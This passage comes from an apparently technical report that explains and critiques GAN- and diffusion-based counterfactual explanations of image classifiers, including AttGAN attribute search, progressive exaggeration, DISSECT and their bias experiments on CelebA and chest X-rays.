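so after 44 iterations the steps are below 1% of their original size. The step sizes of an endless search would add up to only $2/(1-0.9)=20$ and $3/(1-0.9)=30$, and the first 44 iterations use up 99% of both totals. By iteration 500 the factor is about $10^{-23}$. Unless the gradients grow enormously, a query that has not flipped after fifty iterations or so will not flip at all. A failure may therefore be due to the step schedule and not to the classifier.

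The weight $\alpha$ controls how far the code and attributes can move to flip a label without raising the total loss. Suppose the target classifier gives the desired label a probability of 0.01 for the query. The cross-entropy is then 4.61, and it falls to 0.69 when the probability reaches 0.5. With $\alpha=1.5$, reaching the boundary lowers the total loss only if the code and attributes together move less than $(4.61-0.69)/1.5\approx2.6$. Changing one attribute from 0 to 1 adds 1 to this distance. Doubling $\alpha$ halves the limit. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a larger $\alpha$ kept the counterfactuals closer to the queries but flipped fewer labels.

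AttGAN is trained with binary attributes, but He and colleagues found that values between 0 and 1 produce gradual changes in the image. AIP depends on this because it uses gradients to adjust the attributes, which requires continuous values. However, the loss doesn't keep attributes between 0 and 1. With an initial step size of 2 or 3, a moderately large gradient could push "eyeglasses" well past 1, where nobody has checked the decoder's output.

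### What the experiments found

Yang and colleagues trained a gender classifier on CelebA, which reached an accuracy of 95.67%, and searched for counterfactuals of 500 query images. They compared AIP with other methods on two measures.

The first was the flip rate, on which AIP came second. The winner was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard way to make adversarial examples. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and moves each pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction lowers it:

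$$x'=x_0-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x_0),y^{*})\big).$$

The resulting picture looks like the query with faint noise, so its high flip rate has no value as an explanation.

The second measure was the latent perturbation ratio, the size of the change in the latent code. AIP had the lowest ratio of all the methods, but the measure favours it in two ways. First, the codes come from AIP's own encoder, and AIP is built to keep changes in those codes small, while methods that work on pixels are not. Second, the ratio covers $z$ but leaves out $a$. AIP could turn a man into a woman by moving the gender attribute from one end to the other, and the ratio would show no change if $z$ stayed the same. A fairer test of how much of the original person survives would use a network that had no part in any of the searches, such as a face-recognition model.

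The same search also works on text, with a decoder that generates sentences instead of faces. Yang and colleagues also added counterfactuals to a classifier's training data. Accuracy rose from 87.32% to 88.85% in one comparison and from 90.96% to 91.35% in another, reducing errors by about 12% and 4%. These gains suggest that the generated examples are useful for training. They are weaker evidence that the examples explain the classifier's decisions, because extra examples can improve a classifier even if they differ from the originals in features it had been ignoring.

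### When the search can edit the answer itself

In the CelebA experiment, "Male" is both the label that the target classifier predicts and one of the thirteen attributes that the search may change. The easiest way to change the prediction to "female" is therefore to lower that attribute. Rodríguez and colleagues would call this counterfactual trivial.

It may also reveal very little about the classifier. AttGAN's decoder learned what "male" looks like from its own attribute classifier, $C$, which was trained on the same CelebA gender labels as the target classifier. When the search lowers the gender attribute, the decoder changes whatever is needed to change $C$'s output, perhaps the jaw, eyebrows, hair and make-up together. A flip shows that the target classifier gives the edited face the same label as $C$. If the target classifier used only the eyebrows, its label would still flip, but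 the viewer would see all these features change and couldn't tell which one caused it.

A simple control for this is to switch the gender attribute to its opposite value, without any search, and run the target classifier on the result. He et al. evaluated AttGAN in much the same way, editing one attribute at a time and using a separately trained classifier to check whether the edit had worked. Their success rate is in effect the flip rate of a method that makes its edits without using the classifier it is supposed to explain. AIP's flip rate is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the control's.

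Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues described the problem in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* (2019), two years before AIP. They used gradients to search AttGAN's attributes and explain a classifier that separates young faces from old ones. They noted that an unrestricted search would probably end in the "degenerate case" of simply editing the age attribute, so they fixed that attribute and let the other twelve vary. They did not change $z$, and they measured closeness in pixels.

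With age held fixed, three women whom the classifier had labelled young all acquired eyeglasses when their images were changed to be classified as "old". Liu and colleagues then counted eyeglasses in CelebA and found them far more common among the people labelled old, so the classifier could well have learned to treat them as a sign of age. This is a better explanation than a face with added wrinkles, because it points to something that a developer might not expect and can check on real photographs. It doesn't prove that the classifier relies on glasses, because several attributes changed at once in each example and the decoder had learned from the same data, in which glasses and age go together.

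The same kind of search can also be used to attack a classifier. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), a different group from the one behind xGEMs, used AttGAN to fool a gender classifier that was 99.7% accurate. Their search could change only attributes that leave a person's gender as it is, so they counted every flip as an error by the classifier. The table gives its accuracy on 500 edited test faces. For comparison, they also drew ten random attribute settings for each face and kept the one on which the classifier did worst.

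| Attributes that could change | Accuracy after gradient search | Accuracy after the worst of ten random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Joshi and colleagues emphasise the first column of results, in which adding one more attribute lowers accuracy by 31 points. But with five attributes, ten random guesses lowered accuracy far more than the gradient search did, and with six they lowered it about as much. The gradient search must therefore have missed many edits that would have flipped the label. AIP follows gradients through the same editor, though it can also change $z$. So if AIP fails to flip a label without changing the gender attribute, such a flip may still exist.

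Some effects measured with an older editor, Fader Networks, are suspiciously large. An edit meant to change only the shape of the nose cut the gender classifier's accuracy to 14%. The editor probably changed other parts of the face too, since an accurate classifier is unlikely to depend so heavily on the nose. Joshi and colleagues say that attributes like these are difficult to decouple.

### Reading a bias from the attribute vector

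AIP records how far each attribute moved, so its output looks like a list of reasons. Yang and colleagues read it that way when they applied AIP to an age classifier. Because the gender attribute moved during the search, they concluded that the classifier has a gender bias.

This does not follow, because the gradient for a single attribute is again a product of a classifier part and a decoder part. Apart from the distance penalty, attribute $k$ moves in proportion to

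$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial a_k}=\nabla_x\ell\cdot\frac{\partial G}{\partial a_k}.$$

If the decoder gives a face rougher skin whenever it makes the face more male, a classifier that uses only skin texture will produce a gradient on the gender attribute, and the search will change that attribute even though the classifier ignores gender. A change in $a$ shows that the classifier responds to something the decoder changes along with the "male" attribute, but that name comes from the labels and may not describe what the classifier uses.

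Age and gender are likely to be mixed up in this way. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that ACE, a counterfactual method based on diffusion models, put dark patches on some women's chins when it changed them from young to old. The paper attributes the patches to the correlation between beards and age among men. A person can see in the image that such a patch is out of place, but could not tell from an entry in an attribute vector.

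As with xGEMs, a better test for bias compares two classifiers using the same decoder. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser (2020), in *Plausible Counterfactuals*, did this with a pretrained AttGAN and two gender classifiers, one trained on all of the training faces and the other on the same data with every blond woman removed.

Yang and colleagues present counterfactuals as a way to reason about black-box models, but AIP requires access to the target classifier's weights because both of its update rules pass gradients back through the classifier. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser's search needs only the classifier's outputs. It moves a swarm of 100 candidate attribute vectors through the space of possible edits and scores each one on three objectives: how realistic the image is according to the discriminator, how much the target classifier's output changes, and how large the edit is. The user doesn't have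 to choose a weight like $\alpha$ in advance to balance these. The search returns a set of images, none of which is worse than another on all three objectives, and the user can compare the trade-offs.

For the classifier trained on all faces, the search repeatedly gave men blond hair to change the prediction to "female" and gave women darker hair to change it to "male". For the classifier trained without any blond women, the predicted probability of "male" dropped sharply even in images where the man's hair was not blond, and the prediction for the woman changed to "male" through other edits, such as shorter bangs and an older appearance.

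Some of the man's counterfactuals for the second classifier were still blond, though. The only blond people in that classifier's training data were men, so nothing in the data linked blond hair to women. Either the decoder or the randomness of the search probably added the blond hair. If Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser had studied only this classifier, they could easily have blamed it for a bias it did not have. Their comparison rests on a few example faces, and they list gender among the thirteen attributes without saying that they held it fixed, so the experiment's design is more convincing than its results.

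A follow-up, *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022), applied the approach to six generators, including AttGAN. Because the search does not use gradients, it needed many evaluations, 5,000 images for each query. The classifier's label for a photograph of the actor Viggo Mortensen changed to "female" when the search added blond hair, eyeglasses and an open smile, alone or in combination. In CelebA, more men than women wear eyeglasses, but most of the faces with all three features are women's, and the paper concludes that the counterfactuals exploit this bias in the data. This explains where the combination came from, but not whether the classifier or the decoder learned it, since both were trained on CelebA faces.

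### Combinations that the data lack

To isolate one attribute, the decoder has to generate combinations that are rare in the data, such as a woman with a moustache. Parafita and Vitrià (2019) tried AttGAN for this in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* but decided against it. They agree with He and colleagues that AttGAN can give a woman a moustache, but they found that image quality fell as they changed more attributes together, such as moustache, make-up and eyeglasses, and that the results depended heavily on the training loss weights.

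They trace part of the trouble to the adversarial loss. The discriminator penalises anything that looks unlike the training photographs, including well-drawn images with unusual combinations of attributes. A decoder can avoid the penalty by removing features that clash with the moustache, which makes the woman look more like a man. The pressure towards realism keeps adversarial noise out of the picture, but it also makes it harder to test one attribute in isolation. Parafita and Vitrià call this "causal blindness", because the generator has learned only which attributes usually occur together, not which combinations remain possible when somebody deliberately changes one.

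For their own experiment, they looked up each counterfactual in a data set instead of generating it, so no decoder could introduce other changes. The data set contains 480,000 computer-drawn scenes covering every combination of six factors, such as floor colour and object shape. For one scene that a classifier had got wrong, only changing the floor colour, which in turn changed the brightness, produced the right answer. This method needs a collection with every combination of factors, and none exists for photographs of faces.

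*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) adds a causal model of the attributes before the generator. An encoder computes $z$ from the image and its attributes. The user then changes one attribute, the causal model determines which others should change, and the generator produces an image from $z$ and the full set of attributes. If the model says that age affects hair colour but not gender, making a face older may turn the hair grey but should not change the gender. This makes the assumptions explicit, which is an improvement on relying on hidden correlations learned by the decoder. Somebody still has to supply the causal model or learn it from data, and the generator has to follow it. The result is also closer to a prediction about the person than to a test of whether the classifier uses hair colour, because such a test would turn only the hair grey.

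### The dependence on labels

AIP explanations can identify only labelled attributes. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, 2021), which introduced StylEx, raises this objection to attribute-based counterfactuals in general, since they need full or partial supervision for every attribute of interest. He et al. chose their thirteen attributes for their strong visual effect, not because classifiers are likely to use them. If a gender classifier relies on earrings or the background, no entry in $a$ can record it. AIP may still find the change by moving $z$, but the change then has no attribute label, as in any other latent search, and the attribute vector may give the false impression that little has happened.

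Many of the labels are also unreliable. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), people independently marked the forty attributes again. Only twelve attributes had at least 95% agreement, and three had 50%, which is no better than chance. AttGAN uses thirteen attributes, so at least one of them must fall below 95%. When annotators disagree about what "pale skin" means, for example, the decoder learns a mixture of their opinions, and a change in that attribute is hard to interpret even without entanglement.

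Labels can instead be used after the search. Goldwasser and Hooker search for the counterfactual in an ordinary latent space, then use a separate set of image descriptors to measure which attributes differ between the two images. Poor labels can still distort this description, but they no longer determine which images the search can reach. The measurements also describe the finished image, whereas AIP's attribute vector $a$ contains only the instructions given to the decoder. If the decoder added a beard that was not requested, it would appear in the measured differences but not in $a$.

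*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) examines guidance, the usual way to make a diffusion model follow a requested change more strongly, as one cause of unwanted changes. Stronger guidance can also exaggerate attributes that should stay the same, an effect called attribute amplification. To address this, the paper proposes sorting the attributes into groups, such as those the user has changed and those that should remain stable, and guiding each group separately.

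*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds labelled attributes into the generator. Its system, C-VCE, has a layer inside the diffusion model that predicts human-labelled concepts from the image, and a user can switch these concepts on and off while the model generates the counterfactual. On CelebA, C-VCE flips labels at least as often as earlier diffusion methods that use a separate classifier, and its counterfactuals stay closer to the query image. However, its classifier is part of the generator, so C-VCE can only show which concepts its own predictions depend on. A developer who wants to know what an already trained classifier relies on would still need a method like AIP, which explains an existing classifier without changing it.

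## Progressive exaggeration: a generator trained to move the classifier's score by steps

Attribute-informed perturbation edits images with AttGAN, which learned attributes such as "male" and "eyeglasses" from human labels. Progressive exaggeration takes its labels from the target classifier instead. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) trained an encoder and a conditional GAN to redraw a photograph so that the classifier's probability rises or falls by a requested amount. A user can raise the probability of "smiling" in small steps and watch the face change until it is well past the decision boundary.

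Once trained, the networks produce each image in a single pass, without a search, but every classifier needs its own explainer. Singla and colleagues call the method model-agnostic, and it works with any differentiable classifier. However, training needs the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the image, so the method can't explain a classifier that returns only its answers.

### From a requested probability to a picture

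Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the target classifier gives to the label, and let $\delta$ be the requested change. The explainer is a function $\mathcal I_f$ that should satisfy

$$f\big(\mathcal I_f(x,\delta)\big)\approx f(x)+\delta .$$

Conditional GANs usually handle categories better than continuous inputs, so the method cuts the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins. Steps of 0.1 give ten bins. Write $c_f(x,\delta)$ for the number of the bin that contains $f(x)+\delta$. The explainer is then

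$$\mathcal I_f(x,\delta)=G\big(E(x),\,c_f(x,\delta)\big),$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $G$ the generator. Take a face with a smile probability of 0.32, which falls in the fourth bin. A request for 0.5 more makes the target 0.82, in the ninth bin. The encoder turns the photograph into a code, and the generator draws an image from that code and the number nine. The same code serves for all ten bins, so it has to hold everything about the person that should survive the change.

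The bin number enters each of the generator's five main blocks through conditional batch normalisation, in which the bin sets how much the block scales and shifts its internal signals. The bin can therefore affect both the coarse layout of the face and the fine detail.

### Three requirements and their losses

Singla and colleagues require that the generated images look real, that the classifier assign them the requested probability, and that undoing the shift restore the query image.

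A discriminator $D$ enforces realism. It receives an image together with a bin number: a real photograph comes with the bin in which the classifier puts it, and a generated image comes with the bin that the user requested. With $\hat x$ for a generated image and $c$ for its requested bin, the two networks minimise

$$L_D=\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,1-D(x,c_f(x,0)))\big]+\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,1+D(\hat x,c))\big],$$

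$$L_G=-\,\mathbb E\big[D(\hat x,c)\big].$$

The discriminator is trained to score real pairs above 1 and generated pairs below −1, and the generator is trained to raise the scores of its own images. A convincing face can still score low if it doesn't look like the real faces in the requested bin.

The design of the discriminator takes the order of the bins into account. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that it extracts from an image. For bin $k$ its score is

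$$D(x,k)=\psi(\phi(x))+\sum_{i<k}v_i^{\top}\phi(x).$$

The first term scores whether the image looks real, and the second scores whether it fits the bin, using one learned vector $v_i$ for each boundary between neighbouring bins. With ten bins, the score for the third uses the first two vectors and the score for the tenth uses all nine. Neighbouring bins differ by a single vector, so what the discriminator learns about the eighth bin also helps it assess the ninth. A separate vector for each bin would treat neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones.

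The second requirement, agreement with the classifier, has a loss of its own. If $p=f(x)+\delta$ is the requested probability and $q=f(\hat x)$ is what the classifier returns for the generated image, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

When the user requests a score of 0.9, the loss is 0.37 if the classifier returns 0.5 and 0.14 if it returns 0.99. The loss penalizes overshooting as well as falling short, so the user can control the steps. The xGEMs search, by comparison, stops wherever the label switches.

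Two further losses enforce reversibility:

$$L_{rec}=\|x-G(E(x),c_f(x,0))\|_1,\qquad L_{cyc}=\|x-G(E(\hat x),c_f(x,0))\|_1 .$$

The reconstruction loss penalizes differences between the photograph and the generator's output when the requested bin is the one the photograph is already in. For the cycle loss, the encoder takes in the altered face, the generator redraws it for the original bin, and the result should match the photograph. A generator that replaced the person with a smiling stranger could not recover the original face. In the main experiments, the adversarial and classifier losses each have a weight of 1, and the reconstruction and cycle losses each have a weight of 100.

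### Why these losses allow extra changes

Training the generator on the classifier's output might seem to guarantee faithful images. The linear model from the start of the report shows why it doesn't. Suppose the attributes $a$ of the training images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and the classifier's score is $s=w^{\top}a$. Among real images with score $s$, the average attributes are

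$$\mathbb E[a\,|\,s]=\frac{\Sigma w}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}\,s ,$$

and the spread around this average is the same for every $s$. Now let a generator raise the score by $\Delta s$ by changing the attributes by

$$\Delta a=\frac{\Sigma w}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}\,\Delta s .$$

This turns the population of low-scoring images exactly into the population of high-scoring ones, so the discriminator cannot distinguish the two. The score rises by exactly $\Delta s$, which satisfies the classifier loss, and subtracting the same amount restores the original image, which satisfies the cycle loss. Yet the change is along $\Sigma w$, as in a latent search, so it again adds lipstick along with the smile even if the classifier uses only smiles.

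A more faithful generator, one that changed only the smile, would do worse in training. Its high-scoring faces would wear lipstick less often than real high-scoring faces do, and the discriminator could use that difference to tell its faces from real ones. The cycle loss doesn't discourage adding lipstick, because lipstick added with the smile can be removed with it.

Real networks never reach this ideal minimum. Large changes are harder to undo, so the heavy weight on reconstruction probably limits many of them. Also, if the classifier's output jumps from near 0 to near 1, as Theobald and colleagues found for digits, few real photographs fall in the middle bins, and the discriminator has few examples from which to learn what a face with a probability of 0.5 should look like.

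### Image quality and identity

Singla and colleagues compared their explainer with xGEMs on 128 by 128 pixel images. Two of the classifiers classified CelebA faces, and a third detected cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a collection of 224,000 images from 65,000 patients. Besides the FID, they measured face verification, in which a face-recognition network compares the query with the counterfactual. The two count as the same person if the cosine distance between their features is below 0.5.

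| Measure | Classifier | xGEMs | Progressive exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | Smiling | 106.3 | 35.8 |
| | Young | 117.9 | 53.4 |
| | Cardiomegaly | 326.3 | 58.1 |
| Face verification | Smiling | 0% | 85.3% |
| | Young | 0% | 72.2% |

A score of zero is suspicious, and it reflects the particular VAE used more than latent search in general. For xGEMs, Singla and colleagues took a publicly available VAE with its default settings and extended it from 64 to 128 pixels. When Rodríguez and colleagues ran the xGEMs search with DiVE's stronger network, the face-recognition network accepted 91.2% of the smile counterfactuals and 97.4% of the age counterfactuals, both better than progressive exaggeration. Progressive exaggeration still had a better FID than this improved version, at 35.8 against 66.9 for smiles and 53.4 against 59.5 for age. DiVE itself scored better than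 progressive exaggeration on all four measures.

Progressive exaggeration also preserved identity less well for age than for smiles. Singla and colleagues explain that a smile alters a small region, but age affects the whole face. Even a good age edit may therefore lower the verification score. On the X-rays, the explainer preserved the shape and size of the lungs but reproduced finer anatomy, such as the collarbones, less well.

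The classifier's output followed the requested probability almost perfectly for age and less closely for smiles and cardiomegaly. This confirms that the generator can control the output, but it doesn't show which of the visible changes move the probability.

### Scores that improve without the classifier

Singla and colleagues also retrained the explainer for the age classifier with different weights on the losses. The table lists the settings that remove one kind of loss altogether.

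| Setting | FID | Face verification | Latent closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 53.4 | 72.2% | 81.6% |
| No classifier loss | 44.9 | 99.4% | 77.2% |
| No adversarial loss | 67.2 | 99.8% | 96.1% |
| No reconstruction losses | 72.2 | 0% | 16.6% |

Latent closeness is the share of counterfactuals whose latent code is nearer to the code of their own query image than to the codes of other people's counterfactuals. Without the classifier loss, FID and face verification both improve, even though nothing checks how the classifier responds to the finished image. Returning the photograph unaltered would also score well on both measures.

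Without the adversarial loss, verification is almost perfect for a different reason. The remaining losses train the generator to move the classifier's probability and strongly penalize it for losing the original image. Adversarial examples are made with nearly the same objective, so the generator could satisfy these losses by adding faint noise. AttGAN's decoder produced such noise when He and colleagues removed its adversarial loss. The complete method therefore preserves identity less well than two versions that don't work as explainers, one because it need not move the classifier's probability and the other because it need not change the image visibly.

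The exact size of these gaps is uncertain. Face verification changes erratically with the loss weights. It is 99.4% with no classifier loss, 72.2% at a weight of 1, 96.8% at 10 and 42.2% at 100. Cutting the reconstruction weight from 100 to 10 raises it to 88.8%, although a weaker penalty should preserve identity less well. Each setting has only one result, so some of this is probably chance variation between training runs, and the standard setting may have had an unlucky one. Regardless of this noise, neither score measures faithfulness, because neither calculation involves the target classifier.

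### The heart-size test

Doctors define cardiomegaly by the size of the heart, so the generated images for the X-ray classifier can be checked against that definition. Singla and colleagues trained a segmentation network on X-rays with marked organs and used it to outline the heart in each real X-ray. They then aligned each real image with its generated versions and transferred the outline to them. Average heart size increased with the requested probability of cardiomegaly.

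They also compared two groups of real X-rays, one with a classifier probability below 0.1 and the other above 0.9, and used the explainer to move each image to the opposite end of the range. Heart size changed significantly in both directions, with $p$ far below 0.001. This is a success because the explainer could learn about heart size only from the images and the classifier's output.

Singla and colleagues also tested whether the generated hearts match the size of real ones of the kind they imitate. The difference between real and generated hearts had $p>0.01$ for healthy hearts and $p<0.01$ for enlarged ones. They say that they cannot confidently reject equal averages, but the second value suggests that the generated enlarged hearts differ in size from the real ones. The first value also does not establish that the healthy groups are equal, because a test can miss a difference that exists.

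Even a perfect match would not show whether this classifier relies on heart size. Suppose it relied only on pacemakers, and patients with pacemakers tended to have larger hearts. The real X-rays in its top bin would then show larger hearts, and the discriminator would penalize generated images without them. The test shows that the images agree with medical knowledge. To find out whether the classifier uses heart size, one would have to enlarge the heart while keeping everything else the same and see whether the probability rises. The group later ran a study with clinicians on whether such images help people understand a classifier.

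Another experiment does test the classifier, but only for which parts of the image it uses. For each photograph of a face, Singla and colleagues generated the two extremes, with requested probabilities of 0 and 1, and used the absolute difference between them as a map of important pixels. They then replaced the highest-ranked pixels in the photograph with random values. The classifier's accuracy fell much faster than it did with random maps, and about as fast as with maps from standard gradient methods. This suggests that the explainer tends to change regions that matter to the classifier. However, a map that highlights the mouth can't show whether the classifier is using the smile or lipstick.

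### A planted gender bias

The experiment that comes closest to testing faithfulness uses a classifier with a known fault. Singla and colleagues trained one smile classifier on CelebA faces in which everyone who smiled was a man, and another on a gender-balanced set. Following the confounding test from xGEMs, they generated counterfactuals for both and checked the results with a separate gender classifier.

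| Classifier | Requested answer | Generated faces judged male | Gender differs from the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Smiling | 52% | 12% |
| Biased | Not smiling | 18% | 35% |
| Unbiased | Smiling | 48% | 7% |
| Unbiased | Not smiling | 47% | 8% |

The biased classifier's counterfactuals change gender more often than the unbiased classifier's, and removing a smile produces far more women than men, as expected if the classifier associates women with not smiling. The effect nearly disappears when a smile is added. Gender then changes in 12% of cases, only five percentage points more than for the unbiased classifier, and the share of men rises from 48% to 52%. A developer who looked only at the faces with added smiles could easily conclude that the classifier was unbiased.

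How much we can learn about the classifier from even the 35% depends on which photographs were used to train the explainer. Singla and colleagues do not specify this for the biased classifier, but they warn that a GAN trained on biased data will reflect the bias, citing *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* by Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018). Rodríguez and colleagues write that the generator in progressive exaggeration trains on the same data as the classifier in order to detect biases, and they count this as a limitation. The procedure itself would allow either biased or balanced photographs. Luab's unofficial reimplementation, *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration Pytorch*, builds the explainer's input by running a classifier on a set of photographs and sorting its outputs into bins, which would work equally well with either kind.

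If Rodríguez and colleagues are right, the experiment changed the explainer's training data as well as the classifier. One explainer learned from photographs in which only men smile, and the other from photographs in which both men and women do. Suppose a third classifier looked only at the mouth and ignored gender. If its explainer were trained on the biased photographs, the top bin would contain only men, because no women smile in those photographs. The discriminator would then reject smiling women, and the generator would learn to make faces more male as it added the smile. The counterfactuals would wrongly suggest that the classifier had a gender bias.

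Training both explainers on the same balanced photographs would remove this problem. The photographs in the top bin could then differ between the two explainers only because the classifiers sort them differently, so the increases of 5 and 27 points would be good evidence that the classifiers differ. Another control would be to explain the unbiased classifier with an explainer trained on the biased photographs. Any rise above 7% and 8% would then measure how much gender change comes from the photographs alone. Without one of these controls, or a clear statement of the training data, the experiment shows only that the complete pipeline responds to bias somewhere in it.

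Whichever photographs were used, progressive exaggeration seems to have understated the classifier's bias. Its figures of 0.12 and 0.35 look low against the accuracy gaps between men and women of 0.75 and 0.67, which Rodríguez and colleagues also used to judge DiVE. For the unbiased classifier, the gaps were 0.04 and 0.00, and its figures of 0.07 and 0.08 are slightly too high. The comparison is as loose as it was for DiVE, but progressive exaggeration is not very sensitive if its figure is only 0.05 higher for a gap of 0.75 than for a gap of 0.04.

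Part of the reason may be that the confounding test records only complete changes. The gender classifier may still label a face as a woman's after the jaw becomes heavier and the eyebrows thicken, even if these changes are enough to change the smile classifier's score. Singla and colleagues describe the changes for the biased classifier as very subtle and spread over large regions of the face, which fits this explanation.

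### What people noticed

The same paper tested whether people could interpret the images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered three kinds of question. Each item received eight votes, and the majority decided the answer.

In the first test, participants judged which of two versions of a face looked younger or smiled more. When the two came from opposite ends of the range, the majority was right in 94% of cases for age and 89.5% for smiles. When they were not guaranteed to come from opposite ends, accuracy fell to 73% and 66%. In the second test, participants had to say whether age, smile, hairstyle or beard was changing in a series of images. The majority recognised 99% of the smiles, 87% of the beards and 72% of the age changes, but only 50% of the changes to bangs. These results support the claim that the intended change is usually visible.

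For the third, workers saw counterfactuals for the biased and the unbiased smile classifier, 200 query images for each, and chose between "smile" and "smile and gender". The scoring counts "smile" as the correct answer for both classifiers, so the reported accuracy of 93.75% doesn't measure how well workers detected bias. It is the average of 100% for the unbiased classifier and 87.5% for the biased one. In the remaining 12.5% of cases for the biased classifier, workers noticed the gender change, and this lowered the reported accuracy.

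If the correct answer for the biased classifier is "smile and gender", which is what a developer needs to know, the workers' majority answer was right in 25 of 200 cases for that classifier and in all 200 for the unbiased one, or 56.25% overall. Always answering "smile" would score 50%. Agreement between the workers was also poor. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09 for the biased classifier and 0.02 for the unbiased one.

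It would be unfair to blame the workers for this, because in most series there may have been no clear change of gender to see. The gender classifier had found a change in only 12% of the faces with an added smile and 35% of those without. Singla and colleagues note that people detected the bias about as often as the gender classifier did. They add that the bias is much easier to see when the two classifiers' counterfactuals for the same face are side by side, but that in practice a developer would have no unbiased classifier to compare with. In both the human study and the automatic test, a strong bias in the classifier produced only a weak signal in the pictures.

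### One control for several cues

In progressive exaggeration, the user controls only the requested probability. If a classifier relies on smiles, gender and hair colour, all three can change together as the probability rises. The series of images shows their combined effect, but a viewer can't tell how much each attribute contributes, if anything. Smaller steps don't help, because all three attributes can still change in each step.

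Measurements by Rodríguez and colleagues complicate this objection. For the "Young" classifier, progressive exaggeration changed an average of 3.74 attributes per image, fewer than any version of DiVE or xGEMs in their comparison. But only 5.1% of its counterfactuals were non-trivial by their definition, a far smaller share than with the improved xGEMs or DiVE. In the other 95%, the oracle agreed with the classifier that the apparent age had changed. The method therefore changes fairly few attributes, and its changes mostly affect the one the classifier is supposed to detect. A developer looking for hidden cues would learn little from that, even though the images may correctly show the classifier's main behaviour.

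A single control can also hide a cue completely. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 3D Shapes, the computer-drawn scenes that Parafita and Vitrià also used. They trained a classifier to call a scene "colored correctly" if the object was red *or* the floor was cyan. When a scene had neither colour, progressive exaggeration found only one of the two ways to change the classifier's answer.

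The generator's images did well on the usual measures. The classifier gave the desired label to 98.4% of the counterfactual test set, and a network trained to tell generated scenes from real ones was right 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. Yet the images left out half of the classifier's rule. The generator had probably learned to draw every floor colour and object colour, since all of them were in its training data. But changing one colour was enough to get the desired label, and no loss rewarded finding another way to get it.

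Giving the generator a second control was not enough either. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues added one, both controls learned to make the same change. Their own method, DISSECT, keeps the losses of progressive exaggeration and adds a network $R$ that looks at an image before and after a change and guesses which of $K$ controls produced it. With $\bar x_k$ for the image after control $k$ has acted, $\tilde x_k$ for the image after the change has been undone, and $\mathrm{CE}$ for the cross-entropy between the true control and the guess, the extra loss is

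$$L_R=\mathrm{CE}\big(k,\,R(x,\bar x_k)\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(k,\,R(\bar x_k,\tilde x_k)\big).$$

The generator and $R$ minimise this loss together, which pushes each control towards a visibly different change. On 3D Shapes, one control turned the floor cyan and the other turned the object red.

The same experiment on faces used a smile classifier. In its training data, every smiling person had blond hair or bangs, and everyone else had dark hair without bangs. The modified progressive exaggeration again used both of its controls for the same change, while DISSECT used one mainly to make the hair blond and the other to add bangs. A separate network identified which control was active with 95.0% accuracy for DISSECT and 18.7% for the modified version. DISSECT's FID was also slightly better, at 11.1 against 13.3, so separating the changes didn't reduce image quality.

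A third data set, SynthDerm, consists of more than 2,600 artificial images of skin lesions, with surgical markings more common next to melanomas. DISSECT produced separate changes for jagged borders, asymmetry and uneven colour, and another that added surgical markings, a spurious cue. Progressive exaggeration with several controls produced only one vague change.

The data still influence the changes DISSECT makes. $R$ checks that the controls differ from one another, but a control that adds blond hair could still add make-up that the classifier doesn't use. The user must also choose the number of controls in advance, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues say that the method is not guaranteed to find every bias. However, a cue that a single series would hide or mix with others is more likely to appear by itself with DISSECT.

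### Correcting an overconfident classifier

Images generated to have a controlled probability can also serve as training data. Classifiers usually learn from hard labels, which mark an image as a cat or a dog with nothing in between, so they can be almost certain about pictures that a person would find ambiguous. *Augmentation by Counterfactual Explanation* (Singla, Murali and colleagues, 2023) uses a revised version of the explainer to generate ambiguous images and retrains the classifier on them.

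The revised explainer replaces the bins with a continuous vector of probabilities, one for each class, and uses StyleGAN2, a later and stronger GAN, as its generator. The correction then takes four steps:

1. Choose some training images at random, each with an original class and a counterfactual class.
2. For each image, draw several target probabilities $c$ for the original class at random between 0 and 1, and give the counterfactual class $1-c$.
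3. Generate an image for each target, and use the target as its label. An image halfway between a cat and a dog gets the label "50% cat, 50% dog".
4. Mix these images with real ones and continue training the classifier for a few epochs, or passes through the data.

The retraining is meant to widen the decision boundary, so that the classifier's confidence falls gradually as images become more ambiguous. In tests that included photographs of cats and dogs and pictures of skin lesions, the retrained classifiers were more uncertain about ambiguous images and about classes missing from their training data, such as wild animals. They were also more robust to common adversarial attacks, and their answers on ordinary images changed little.

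For images of a completely different kind, such as a celebrity's face shown to a skin-lesion classifier, Singla and colleagues instead reuse the explainer's discriminator, which has learned what the training images look like. If the discriminator's score for an image falls below a threshold, the system returns no answer.

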